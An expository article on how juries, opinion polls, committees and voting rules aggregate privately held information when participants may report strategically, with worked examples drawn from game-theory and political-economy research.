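# Information aggregation from many privately informed senders in polls, committees and juries

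## The problem: scattered clues, differing interests and a shared decision

Information aggregation is the process by which a group turns its members' private knowledge into a single decision. Juries, electorates, committees, opinion polls and panels of expert advisers all do this. Each member holds a small, unreliable piece of evidence about the same fact, and nobody sees all the pieces. If everyone reported their evidence honestly, combining it would be a problem in statistics. But people choose what to report, and sometimes a person gets a better outcome by misreporting what they know. Game theorists and political economists study when the group finds the truth despite this incentive.

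A jury of twelve must convict or acquit a defendant. Whether the defendant is guilty is the *state*, the unknown fact that everyone wants the decision to match. The jurors sat through the same trial but noticed different things, and each has a *signal*, a private and noisy clue that points to either guilt or innocence. The signal's accuracy, p, is the probability that it is correct. Suppose that p is 0.6 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

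In another example, a mayor must decide how much a town should spend on a flood wall, from $0 to $100 million, and polls the residents first. The state is the best level of spending, and a resident's signal is a rough estimate of that level, based on how high the water came on their own street. The residents are *senders*, people who hold signals and send reports. The mayor is the *receiver*, who hears the reports and decides.

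### Weighing the clues

Before hearing any evidence, a juror has some *prior belief* about how likely guilt is. Bayes's rule gives the correct way to revise it, and the rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds of guilt after the signal = odds of guilt before × (chance of that signal if guilty ÷ chance of that signal if innocent)

With an accuracy of 0.6, a signal that points to guilt turns up 60% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 40% of the time if not. So it multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A signal that points to innocence divides them by 1.5. If the odds start out even, one signal that points to guilt raises the probability of guilt to 60%.

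If all twelve jurors reveal their signals, guilty and innocent signals cancel in pairs and only the difference matters. Eight guilty signals against four innocent ones leave a surplus of four, which gives odds of guilt of 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%. Nine against three leaves a surplus of six, which gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 92%.

Whether 84% is enough to convict depends on the juror. A juror's *threshold of doubt*, q, is the probability of guilt above which they want to convict. A juror with a q of 0.8 would convict on eight guilty signals out of twelve, while one with a q of 0.9 would want nine. If the count is eight to four, they disagree about the verdict even though they agree about the facts and how to read the evidence. In the flood-wall case, the same kind of disagreement takes the form of a *bias*, the gap between what a sender and the receiver would want if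 both knew the same facts. A resident who lives by the river may want ten million more than the mayor does, however bad the floods are.

Because of the prior, a vote can also be *sincere* without being *informative*. A sincere vote is the one a juror would cast if the choice were hers alone, given only the prior and her own signal. An informative vote follows her signal. Suppose a juror starts out 80% sure of guilt, at odds of 4 to 1, and then gets a signal of innocence. The odds fall to about 2.7 to 1, which is still a 73% chance of guilt. If her threshold is one half, she sincerely votes to convict despite her signal. She would also vote to convict after a signal of guilt, so nobody could infer her signal from her vote.

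### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for asking many people rests on a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists its usual premises: there are exactly two options, everyone picks one, and voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent in their judgments. Under these conditions, the probability that a majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

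If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. With weaker signals, accuracy still rises as voters are added, but more slowly. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 84% of the time. When individual accuracy is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time would reach the right answer only about 2% of the time.

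The figure rises because two voters added to an odd-numbered group are more likely to overturn a wrong majority than a right one. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both vote against it. When p is above one half, they overturn a wrong majority more often than a right one by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 at an accuracy of 0.6. The figure approaches certainty because of the law of large numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. In a big group the share of correct votes settles near p, so if p is above one half, that share is too.

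The theorem's conclusion can fail when its premises don't hold. If two voters have an accuracy of 0.6 and an expert has an accuracy of 0.9, majority rule among the three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. Independence is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Jurors' signals resemble each other because they all reflect the same guilt or innocence, so modern versions of the theorem require only that signals be independent given the state. If the defendant is innocent, for example, one juror's mistake must not make another's more likely. A convincing lie from a single witness can violate this condition by misleading several jurors at once.

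A similar theorem applies to the poll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if residents' estimates are independent, come from the same distribution and are right on average, then by the law of large numbers their average converges to the true value as the number of residents grows. If individual estimates typically miss by 20 million, the average of 400 of them typically misses by 1 million. But if every resident adds 10 million to their honest estimate, the average will be about 10 million too high whether 400 or 400,000 residents answer.

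That last case breaks a premise missing from Karge's list, which is that people vote according to the judgments they have formed. The jury theorem treats each vote as the voter's signal. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) pointed out that most proofs of the theorem assumed honest voting, and that this assumption seems harmless but isn't. Most later work on juries, polls and committees starts from the question of whether people report what they know, and what happens to the theorem if they don't.

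### Two reasons to misreport

One reason is self-interest, or at least a difference in aims. The resident by the river wants a higher wall than the mayor would choose, so the resident gains by exaggerating if the mayor takes answers at face value. Likewise, a juror who needs less evidence to convict than the others do may overstate what she saw to get a conviction.

The other reason a voter may not follow her own clue applies even when everyone wants the same thing, as Austen-Smith and Banks showed. A single vote matters only when it is *pivotal*, that is, when it changes the outcome given what the others do. A voter who supposes her vote is pivotal can infer something about how the others voted, and so about what they know, and this information can outweigh her own clue. A juror who only wants a correct verdict may then vote against her clue. Remedies for differing interests, such as choosing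 jurors who share the same values, don't solve this problem.

Game theorists predict what people will do by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each person, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Here, a strategy is a plan for what to report after each possible signal. The receiver knows the senders' plans but not their signals, and uses Bayes's rule to work out how much each report is worth. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium only if no sender gains by deviating alone. Strategic voting by everyone can also fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a juror who votes against her own signal for strategic reasons assumes that her colleagues are voting honestly. If they all reason as she does, their votes carry no information, and she no longer has that reason to vote against her signal.

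### Advice, fixed rules and binding votes

What people report depends heavily on what happens to the reports, and three arrangements come up again and again.

In the loosest arrangement, the mayor listens and then does as she likes. Economists call this *cheap talk*: senders can say anything without penalty, nobody can verify their reports, and the reports do not bind the receiver. Most opinion polls and most expert advice work this way. Cheap talk always has an uninformative equilibrium, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, calls babbling. If the mayor ignores every answer, residents lose nothing by answering at random, and if they answer at random, she is right to ignore them. This can happen even when the mayor and residents have identical interests.

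The mayor might instead make a binding promise, before the poll, to spend exactly the median answer. The ability to fix in advance how reports will determine the decision is called *commitment*. It helps because she can choose a rule that encourages honest answers. Without it, she will always do what looks best once the answers are in, and residents who foresee that will adjust their answers accordingly.

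In a binding vote, the ballots settle the matter without a separate receiver, under a rule such as simple majority or unanimity that is usually set by a law or constitution. Nobody can decide after the count that eight to four was not convincing enough. Ballots are also crude, since a juror can vote guilty or not guilty but cannot report being 60% sure.

If senders could prove what they know, the receiver would have reason to suspect those who stayed silent. Sobel describes what happens when every sender wants the receiver to think as highly of her as possible. The sender with the best news proves it, the sender with the next best news then has reason to set herself apart from those who remain, and so on until everyone has revealed everything. With cheap talk, the same senders would reveal nothing, since all of them would make the most flattering claim. A juror can't document her sense that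 a witness was lying, and people can't document most of what they tell pollsters.

### Why one biased adviser can only be vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes the middle ground between full honesty and babbling for a single sender. Suppose that the town's engineer knows the best level of spending exactly but always wants 10 million more than the mayor does. If the mayor believed precise figures, an engineer who knew that the right answer was 40 million would say 50. If she subtracted 10 from whatever he said, he would say 60, so precise reports cannot be credible, but vague ones can. Suppose also that every level from 0 to 100 million is equally likely beforehand, and that both people's losses grow with the square of the distance from their ideal. Then there is an equilibrium in which the engineer says only "low" when the right figure is below 30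 and "high" when it is above. The mayor spends the midpoint of the range she hears, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the right figure is exactly 30, the engineer would like 40, which is 25 away from both, so he is indifferent. Below 30 he prefers to say "low", because "high" would raise spending too far above his ideal, and above 30 he prefers to say "high". With a bias of 10 million, he can credibly use at most two messages. With a bias of 1 million he can use up to seven, and at 25 million or more he can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium effectively reports only which interval the state lies in. With some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sets of preferences draw closer.

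The engineer in this example knows everything, yet the mayor learns little. Each resident knows far less, but there are thousands of them, and it is not obvious whether their number makes up for their bias or adds to the noise.

### What it means for a group to succeed

The usual standard is *full information aggregation*. A procedure meets it if, as the group grows, the decision becomes almost certain to match the one that the group, or the receiver, would make if all signals were public. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) apply this test to elections in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections with Private Information*, asking whether the winner would change if everyone's private information became common knowledge. The standard concerns how well a group uses the evidence it has, so a group can aggregate its signals perfectly and still be wrong if they all share a flaw.

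Aggregating information is different from voting honestly, and each can occur without the other. Imagine a very large jury and a one-sided trial, after which 80% of jurors get a guilty signal if the defendant is guilty and 60% get one even if he is innocent. If everyone honestly votes their signal and the majority decides, the jury will almost always convict, even when the defendant is innocent, because both percentages are above the 50% cutoff. Anyone who saw the tally could tell 80% from 60%, so a rule requiring 70% of votes to convict would separate the two cases almost perfectly.

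In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of a two-candidate election, voters differ in both their preferences and their information. In equilibrium, almost all of them ignore their private signals, but the election still fully aggregates information, because a tiny share of a huge electorate can be a great many people, and their votes decide a close race. This result depends on voters knowing how preferences are distributed in the population. When that distribution is uncertain, Feddersen and Pesendorfer found, elections generally fail to aggregate information fully, even though the share of voters who act on their signals no longer shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

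## Truthful answers in opinion polls

An opinion poll is cheap talk with many senders, and their honesty can depend on how many people are polled. A resident who wants a slightly higher flood wall than the mayor does may answer honestly if the mayor polls eight people but lie if the mayor polls eighty, even with the same evidence and aims.

### Why honesty depends on the size of the poll

Suppose that each resident has one yes-or-no signal, such as whether water reached the front door in the last flood. The state is the best level of spending, measured in units of $100 million, and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each signal is "yes" with a probability equal to the state. If the best level of spending is $30 million, for example, each resident has a 30% chance of having seen water at the door.

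The mayor polls n residents, and k of them say yes. If they all answer honestly, Bayes's rule gives her best estimate:

estimate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If her losses grow with the square of the distance from her ideal, she spends this amount. With no answers, she would spend one half, or $50 million. Changing one answer from no to yes raises k by one, so it raises spending by 1/(n + 2).

Now take a resident with a bias of b, who always wants b more than the mayor does, and who saw no water at her door. If she answers honestly, the mayor ends up with the same evidence that the resident would want her to use, and spending falls short of the resident's ideal by exactly b. If she lies, spending rises by 1/(n + 2). When that step is more than twice b, the lie overshoots her ideal by more than honesty undershoots it, so she tells the truth. Honesty therefore requires:

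b ≤ 1 ÷ (2(n + 2))

The same limit applies in reverse to residents who want less than the mayor does.

A resident who wants an extra $5 million has a bias of 0.05. In a poll of two people, a false yes would raise spending by $25 million and leave it $20 million above her ideal. She answers honestly, because that leaves spending only $5 million below her ideal. In a poll of 98, a false yes would raise spending by only $1 million and cut the shortfall to $4 million, so she lies. She answers honestly in polls of up to eight people, and a resident who wants only $1 million more does so in polls of up to 48.

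Polling more people doesn't get around this limit. Suppose every resident wants $5 million more than the mayor, and each one either reports honestly or gives an answer that reveals nothing. Even if the mayor polls a thousand residents, at most eight can be honest in equilibrium. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about $29 million with no poll to about $13 million with eight honest answers, and goes no lower. If the residents want only $1 million more, up to 48 can be honest, which reduces her error to about $6 million.

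Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013), in *Strategic information transmission networks*, derived the corresponding limit for a receiver who also holds a signal of her own. Their limit has n + 3 in place of n + 2, so the largest honest polls shrink to seven and 47 people. A better-informed mayor reacts less to each answer, so her own clue takes the place of one respondent.

They also found that a respondent's honesty depends on who else hears her answer. Suppose the mayor and a county official are planning separate flood defences and both read the same published poll. The mayor wants to spend $10 million less than one resident would like, and the official wants to spend $10 million more. If the resident spoke to each privately, she would exaggerate the flood danger when talking to the mayor and play it down when talking to the official, unless very few others were advising them. In public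 she has to give both the same answer, and a lie that moves one decision towards her ideal moves the other away from it. If the mayor and the official are equally well informed, these effects cancel and she tells the truth.

### Centrists and extremists

*Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) first derived the limit on the size of honest polls, using a model in which a policymaker polls constituents with different ideologies. As Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2008) describe the model in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling*, each constituent receives a two-valued signal and gives a two-valued answer. Preferences satisfy the general conditions of Crawford and Sobel's model of a single adviser, so the results do not depend on squared losses. Everyone can answer honestly only if the poll is fairly small and the constituents' ideologies are fairly similar,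 and for any set of ideologies, the size of an honest poll has a finite limit.

Morgan and Stocken then studied bigger polls, where some people lie. They found an equilibrium with two groups of respondents. Centrists, whose ideologies are close to the policymaker's, answer truthfully. Extremists give the answer that pushes policy their way, whatever their signals. As the poll grows, each answer has less influence, so only respondents closer to the policymaker remain honest. The share of centrists shrinks towards zero, but their number grows without limit. If the policymaker is moderate, with enough constituents on either side of her, the poll can fully aggregate information.

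Suppose that residents of the flood-wall town have biases spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, so that they range from wanting $50 million less than the mayor to wanting $50 million more. For simplicity, suppose also that the mayor knows each respondent's bias and ignores anyone too extreme to be believed. If 10,000 people answer and h of them are honest, the honest ones must have biases within 1/(2(h + 2)) of zero. That range contains 10,000/(h + 2) people, so h(h + 2) must be about 10,000, and h is 99.

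| People polled | Honest answers | Mayor's typical miss | Typical miss if everyone were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | $12 million | $4 million |
| 10,000 | 99 | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | $1.3 million | $0.04 million |

When respondents are strategic, the mayor still approaches the right answer as the poll grows, but very slowly. To halve her typical error, she needs to poll about sixteen times as many people, compared with four times as many when respondents are honest.

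In Morgan and Stocken's model, the policymaker cannot see respondents' biases, so she cannot exclude the extremists' answers. The mayor has to count a "yes" from someone who would have said yes regardless along with a "yes" from someone who saw water at the door. By a rough calculation, about 440 of the same 10,000 residents would answer honestly, over four times as many as when she can see their biases. Her typical error still rises from $4 million to about $10 million.

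More people are honest in this case because the mayor reacts too little to each answer. She must allow for the chance that a "no" came from an extremist, whereas a centrist knows that her own "no" is genuine. Suppose a resident wants $2 million more than the mayor but saw no flooding. She expects the mayor to give her evidence too little weight and overspend by more than $2 million, so she still says no. The extra honest answers don't make up for the thousands of worthless ones.

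Morgan and Stocken found that full aggregation is also impossible if the policymaker is ideologically isolated, meaning that no residents want nearly the same policy as she does. If every resident wants at least $5 million more than the mayor, for example, nobody remains honest as the influence of each answer shrinks towards zero. She can be isolated even if her preferred spending is exactly in the middle of the town's range. Suppose that half the residents want $20 million more than she does and the other half want $20 million less. A poll of one person would move spending by $33 million, which keeps that person honest only if their bias is below about $17 million. So even a resident polled alone would not answer truthfully.

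### Correcting the results

Standard polling statistics treat each answer as an honest report from a random member of the public. Morgan and Stocken showed that this assumption leads to biased estimates and the wrong margin of error if respondents are strategic, and constructed estimators that account for strategic answers.

Suppose that, in the town with hidden biases, 440 of the 10,000 respondents are honest, 4,780 always say yes and 4,780 always say no. If the best level of spending is $80 million, about 352 of the honest residents say yes, which brings the total to 5,132, or 51.3%. A pollster who treats every answer as honest would recommend spending $51 million, with a margin of error of about $1 million either way. That is about $29 million too low, but the narrow margin makes it look reliable.

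A pollster who understood the respondents' strategies would subtract the 4,780 automatic yeses and divide the remaining 352 by 440, which gives the correct figure of 80%. But dividing by a number this small also magnifies the sampling error, and the true margin of error is about $22 million either way.

The correction also requires the pollster to know how many extremists are on each side. If 100 more people than she expected always say yes and 100 fewer always say no, an error of 1% of the sample, her corrected estimate will be about $23 million too high. Polling more people would not remove this bias. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's elections had a similar weakness when voters were unsure how preferences were distributed.

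### Polls and referendums

If the mayor can't get honest answers from a poll, she could let the residents decide by referendum. Morgan and Stocken compared the two methods for a choice between two policies. According to Bernhardt and colleagues' account, citizens always convey some information in a referendum, but in some cases no equilibrium of a poll conveys any.

Suppose that a mayor polls residents before deciding whether to build a wall of fixed height, and that every resident would build it on clearly weaker evidence than she requires. In a large poll, one answer changes her decision only if she is close to undecided. But evidence that leaves her undecided is more than enough to convince the residents, so they all say yes whatever evidence they have seen, and she learns nothing from the poll.

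In a referendum, the wall goes ahead if the yes votes reach a fixed share, and the mayor cannot discount them afterwards. Her standard of evidence therefore no longer determines when a vote matters. One vote can be decisive when the residents themselves are unsure, which gives them a reason to vote according to their signals. But the referendum also lets people who want the wall more than the mayor does make the decision.

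### Polls about what people want

Many polls ask people what they want instead of what they know, and these have a related problem. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, considered a decision maker who wants to please everyone as far as possible but doesn't know what each person wants. A single respondent has no conflict with the decision maker and can simply say what he wants, but with two or more respondents, complete honesty is never an equilibrium.

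Suppose a mayor of this kind polls ten residents, whose preferred spending levels are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100 million. A resident who wants $80 million expects the others to average $50 million. If the mayor believes the answers she hears, his honest answer leads to expected spending of $53 million, and claiming to want $100 million raises that to $55 million. So residents who want more than average overstate, those who want less understate, and both exaggerate more as the group grows. The mayor is choosing her best response to the answers, but residents would have the same incentive to exaggerate under a rule that mechanically averaged them.

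Kawamura found that people still answer yes-or-no questions truthfully despite this incentive to exaggerate, however many respond. A resident who can say only whether he wants more or less than $50 million cannot exaggerate by how much. This may help explain why surveys often ask people simply to agree or disagree, even on matters of degree. Morgan and Stocken assumed two possible answers, whereas Kawamura's model lets respondents say anything. Even so, in some settings the most informative communication in that model approaches a choice between two messages as the number of respondents grows.

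*Eliciting information from a large population* (Kawamura, 2013), a later paper on social surveys, supposes that the decision maker also doesn't know how preferences are distributed in the population. Because respondents exaggerate, she cannot identify the true distribution even with an arbitrarily large sample. She may do better by asking fewer people, each of whom then has more influence and less reason to exaggerate. This is particularly likely if she has little prior knowledge.

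Politicians also use polls to decide what to promise. In *Polling games and information revelation in the Downsian framework*, Meirowitz (2005) studied two candidates who care only about winning. Before they choose their platforms, a pollster asks a random sample of voters for their ideal policies on a left-right scale. Each candidate wants to be close to the median voter, the one with half the electorate on either side, so both choose the same platform, their best guess of that voter's ideal policy. The two candidates therefore look like a single policymaker to a respondent.

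A respondent who is somewhat right of centre and expects both candidates' platforms to end up to her left can pull them towards her by claiming to be further right than she is. Meirowitz found that honest answers are an equilibrium only in exceptional cases, and that a slight change in the model's assumptions would eliminate them. This remains true if the candidates see only a summary, such as the median answer, because they can still interpret it as they like.

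A poll that asks only which party or candidate people prefer can still convey some information. But some people answer in order to shift the platforms, so those who name a candidate may not be the ones who will vote for her. Meirowitz also showed that asking for exact positions can produce equilibria that are no more informative than this simple question. In those equilibria, everyone claims to be at one extreme or the other, so a pollster who took the answers literally would conclude that the electorate was severely polarised even if most voters were moderates.

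### Polls that affect turnout

Respondents can have a reason to lie even when the candidates' platforms are fixed, because published polls may affect who votes. If voting takes time and effort, people vote only if their ballots have a good enough chance of being pivotal. Supporters of the trailing candidate have more reason to turn out, because their votes bring the race closer to a tie while votes for the leader move it further away. This is called the *underdog effect*. A respondent who wants candidate A to win can exploit it by telling the pollster that she supports B. If the poll then shows A behind, more of A's supporters and fewer of B's will turn out.

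Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, found that honest answers can be an equilibrium if the electorate is small and voting costs are negligible, but not if the electorate is large or the costs are significant. Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, explains their example with three voters. If two of them learn that they agree, and voting costs are low enough, the underdog effect disappears and the two are likely to win. Each voter's gain from revealing a majority of two outweighs what a lie would have gained in other cases. Burke and Taylor also found that an honest poll can make people better off on average, because members of the minority learn that they are likely to lose and stay at home.

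Luxen's own model has a large electorate whose members don't know which candidate has more support. If all respondents are strategic, no equilibrium of the poll conveys any information. She also considered a poll in which a fixed share of respondents always tell the truth, and found it informative only if that share is more than half. Strategic respondents gain by naming the candidate they oppose, so honest respondents must outnumber them for the results to favor the candidate with more support.

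The damage to the election may be small, however. Earlier models in which everyone faces the same cost of voting implied that an accurate poll could give both candidates an equal chance of winning even when one had a clear majority, because the minority's higher turnout fully offset its smaller numbers. Luxen assumed that costs vary from person to person and found that higher turnout offsets only part of the minority's disadvantage. In a very large election, the majority's candidate almost surely wins whether the poll is accurate, misleading or absent.

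Polls can get truthful answers under other assumptions about voters. *Informational roles of pre-election polls* adds a poll to a model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer in which some voters are unsure of the state of the world. It finds an equilibrium in which everyone answers the poll truthfully and then votes. The candidate who leads the poll may still lose the election, but the poll can help voters choose the better candidate.

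### Evidence from real respondents

People do give false answers to surveys, but researchers usually attribute this to motives other than a wish to influence policy. A well-known example is the *Bradley effect*, a disputed name for gaps between polls and results when a white candidate runs against a non-white one. *Rationalizing systematic discrepancies between election outcomes and opinion polls* (2022) links it to a broader tendency to hide opinions that might attract criticism. A respondent with this motive wants to look good to the interviewer, and would have the same reason to lie in a poll of five people as in one of five thousand.

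Partisan surveys are similarly hard to interpret. Democrats and Republicans often give very different probabilities for the same event, such as a candidate's victory. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the two groups may really disagree, or they may exaggerate in favour of their own side. Proposed reasons for exaggerating include protecting one's self-image and "cheerleading", or using a factual question to show support for a party. Such exaggerated answers could look just like those of Morgan and Stocken's extremists, so they wouldn't show that respondents were trying to change policy.

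Laboratory experiments can directly create a strategic motive to lie. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard gave each of three players a private clue about how much a shared project would return, and let them send messages before deciding how much to contribute. Each player could gain by exaggerating the return to get the others to contribute more. Their messages were mostly truthful, and the others acted on them. This is evidence against assuming that people lie whenever they would gain from it, although a three-player laboratory game is very different from a national poll.

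The evidence on turnout is mixed too. Luxen cites experiments that found an underdog effect, but also one by Agranov and colleagues that did not. A preference for voting for the winner could explain the results of that experiment. A study of French elections by Morton and colleagues found that publishing exit polls while voting continued lowered turnout and increased voting for the expected winner. If voters tend to support whoever is ahead in the polls, a respondent helps her candidate by truthfully saying that she supports him.

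The incentive to lie in a large poll may also be too weak to matter. In a poll of 998 residents, one false yes raises spending on the flood wall by $100,000. A resident who wants an extra $5 million gains by lying, but so little that a mild dislike of dishonesty could keep her truthful. The models leave out this dislike, and if many people feel it, large polls will be much more informative than the models predict. Researchers could run a sharper test by telling people how many others are being polled and checking whether they become less honest as that number grows, since fear of criticism and party loyalty would not obviously produce that pattern.

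## Averages and medians of strategic reports

The mayor in these polls can usually interpret the answers however she likes. If she instead commits to a formula for turning answers into a decision, the two simplest are the average and the median, which give people very different reasons to exaggerate.

Five council members must decide how much to spend on the flood wall, from $0 to $100 million. Their ideal amounts, in millions, are 10, 20, 30, 90 and 95. We assume for now that these ideals would not change if the members shared what they knew. We also assume that their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each member has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. If all five state their ideals honestly, the average is 49 and the median is 30.

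### Why averaging invites exaggeration

Averaging gives the council members the same incentive to exaggerate that Kawamura found in polls about what people want. The member who wants 30 can lower the average from 49 to 43 by reporting 0, and the member who wants 90 can raise it by reporting 100. Once everyone has adjusted, the three who want the least all report 0 and the other two report 100, so the average is 40. The three would still like to spend less and the other two more, but no one can report less than 0 or more than 100.

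Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging has exactly one equilibrium outcome when preferences are single-peaked and everyone knows everyone else's ideal. In equilibrium, anyone whose ideal is above the average must report the maximum, because otherwise they could raise the average, and anyone whose ideal is below it must report the minimum. Two different averages can't both be equilibrium outcomes, because the higher one would require more people to report the maximum, but fewer people have ideals above it.

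Only a member whose ideal equals the final outcome can report anything between the extremes. For example, if the third member wanted 45 instead of 30, he would understate his ideal and report 25, which together with two reports of 0 and two of 100 gives an average of 45.

Renault and Trannoy also found a simple formula for the outcome. For five people with equal weight, the outcome is the median of their five true ideals and the fixed numbers 20, 40, 60 and 80. The fixed numbers are the averages that result when one, two, three or four people report 100 and the rest report 0. In the council's case, the nine numbers in order are 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 95, and the middle one is 40.

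An average of honest reports reflects how much each person wants, but an average of strategic reports loses most of this information. If the two biggest spenders wanted 50 and 55 instead of 90 and 95, the honest average would fall from 49 to 33. The strategic average would stay at 40, because the same two people would still report 100.

Even so, a minority can do better under strategic averaging than under the median. This was Renault and Trannoy's main interest, and they give the example of Ontario, where households could choose whether their property taxes funded the public school board or a separate one. This amounts to averaging the households' votes, weighted by the tax each pays. If 60% of equal taxpayers want all the money to go to one system and 40% want it all to go to the other, averaging splits it 60–40, while the median gives it all to the system the larger group prefers.

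In a later paper, Renault and Trannoy examined how far exaggeration can move the average in a large group. If the honest average is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, the strategic average is within roughly 20 points of it, while the median can be almost anywhere. The two averages differ most when about 71% of people want slightly more than 71 and everyone else wants 0. The honest average is then about 50, but the strategic average is 71 because the 71% all report 100.

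### Why the median is strategyproof

Under the median rule, a council member's report affects the outcome only by falling above or below it. With honest reports, the median is 30, so the member who wants 30 is already satisfied. The member who wants 10 would like a lower figure, but any report below 30 leaves the median where it is, and a report above 30 raises it. The member who wants 90 would like a higher figure, but claiming to want 100 changes nothing, and she can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which lowers it.

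The same reasoning works for any set of reports, so nobody needs to guess what the others will say. A rule is *strategyproof* if reporting one's true preference is best whatever the others report. The statistician Francis Galton recommended the median in 1907, partly because it is hard to manipulate.

This result requires single-peaked preferences. A council member might want to spend 80 on a proper wall, but prefer spending nothing to spending 40 on a wall too low to help. If the others report 0, 0, 40 and 95, her honest report of 80 makes the median 40, the outcome she likes least. She can lower the median to 0 by reporting 0.

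Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified the strategyproof rules for people with single-peaked preferences. He considered rules that ask people only for their ideal points and treat everyone alike. He also required efficiency, which rules out an outcome if some other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of people's reports and a set of fixed extra ballots, which number one fewer than the people. Whoever designs the rule chooses where to put these ballots before anyone reports. With five council members there are four of them, and their positions can change the outcome a great deal:

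| Fixed extra ballots | Outcome for the council | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Chooses the lowest report |
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | Chooses the ordinary median |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | Gives the same outcome as strategic averaging |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | Stays at 50 unless all five want more or all five want less |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 95 | Chooses the highest report |

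With fixed ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the council can reach the same outcome as strategic averaging while everyone reports honestly. Freeman and colleagues showed that evenly spaced ballots give the only proportional rule of this kind (as recounted in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021). A rule is proportional if, when everyone wants either 0 or 100, the outcome equals the percentage who want 100.

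The average is not on Moulin's list. If people who want more than the current outcome can raise it by reporting a higher number, they will sometimes benefit from exaggerating. Under a strategyproof rule, the outcome therefore can't depend on how far above or below it a report lies. Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging doesn't solve the problem. The five council members would exaggerate just as much, still reporting three zeros and two hundreds. The average of the remaining three reports would be 33, which is closer to the median of 30.

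A designer has a few more options if she knows that people dislike an outcome above their ideal as much as one the same distance below it, as they do when losses grow with the square of the distance. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, showed that some rules with sudden jumps are then strategyproof too. Suppose that a single person's report decides between spending 40 and spending 60, and the rule picks whichever is closer to the report. Someone whose ideal is 48 will answer honestly if she prefers the closer amount. But if she minds underspending much more than overspending, she prefers 60 and will report an ideal above 50 to get it.

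### The statistical price of the median

When people are estimating an unknown state instead of stating their tastes, accuracy is a good reason to prefer the average to the median. If reports are honest, independent and normally distributed around the truth, the median has about 57% more variance than the average in large samples, so it takes about 157 reports for the median to be as accurate as the average of 100. For example, if residents' estimates of the best spending level typically miss by $20 million, the average of 100 estimates typically misses by $2 million and the median by $2.5 million.

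But a few extreme reports can outweigh this advantage. Suppose that the best level is $40 million and that ten of the 100 residents report $100 million whatever they have seen. Their reports raise the average by about $6 million and the median by only about $3 million. With only three such residents, the two rules are about equally accurate. If the scale had no upper limit, the ten could push the average as high as they liked, but they could not move the median any further.

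Polling more people doesn't remove either error if the same share exaggerates. The median can also be far off when many people exaggerate. If 40 of the 100 residents always said $100 million, it would be about $19 million too high. Still, unlike Morgan and Stocken's corrected estimators, the median can be used without knowing how many people exaggerate or in which direction.

### Averaging private signals

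How many people exaggerate depends partly on the rule for combining their reports. *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2008) models a panel whose members each have a private signal and a publicly known bias. A central authority averages their reports without adjusting for possible lying. In the simplest version, each member wants the decision to equal the average of everyone's true signals plus that member's own bias. In one of the paper's examples, a museum asks its experts what a Monet is worth before bidding on it. Some of them want the museum to own more Monets, so they have a reason to overstate the painting's value.

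To raise the average of n reports by some amount, a member must raise their own report by n times as much. Someone who wants to add 2 points to the average must overstate by 10 in a panel of five and by 100 in a panel of fifty. The risk of overshooting, which keeps some people honest in Morgan and Stocken's yes-or-no polls, disappears when people can choose exactly how much to exaggerate.

Members also respond to one another's exaggeration. Suppose two experts report on a scale of 0 to 100, and one wants the result to be 5 points above the average of their true signals while the other wants it to be 5 points below. If the second is honest, the first adds 10 to his signal. The second then does best to subtract 20, the first responds by adding 30, and so on. Rausser and colleagues call this a tug-of-war, and only the ends of the scale stop it. They proved that when members' biases differ, at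 most one member is unconstrained by the ends of the scale in equilibrium.

If each expert's signal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the first expert adds about 45 points to his signal and the second subtracts about 45 from hers. The first then reports 100 whenever his signal is above 55, and the second reports 0 whenever hers is below 45. Their exaggerations differ by about 90 points, although their ideal results differ by only 10. The exaggerations mostly cancel out, but so many different signals lead to the same report of 0 or 100 that the result typically misses the average of their honest reports by about 10 points.

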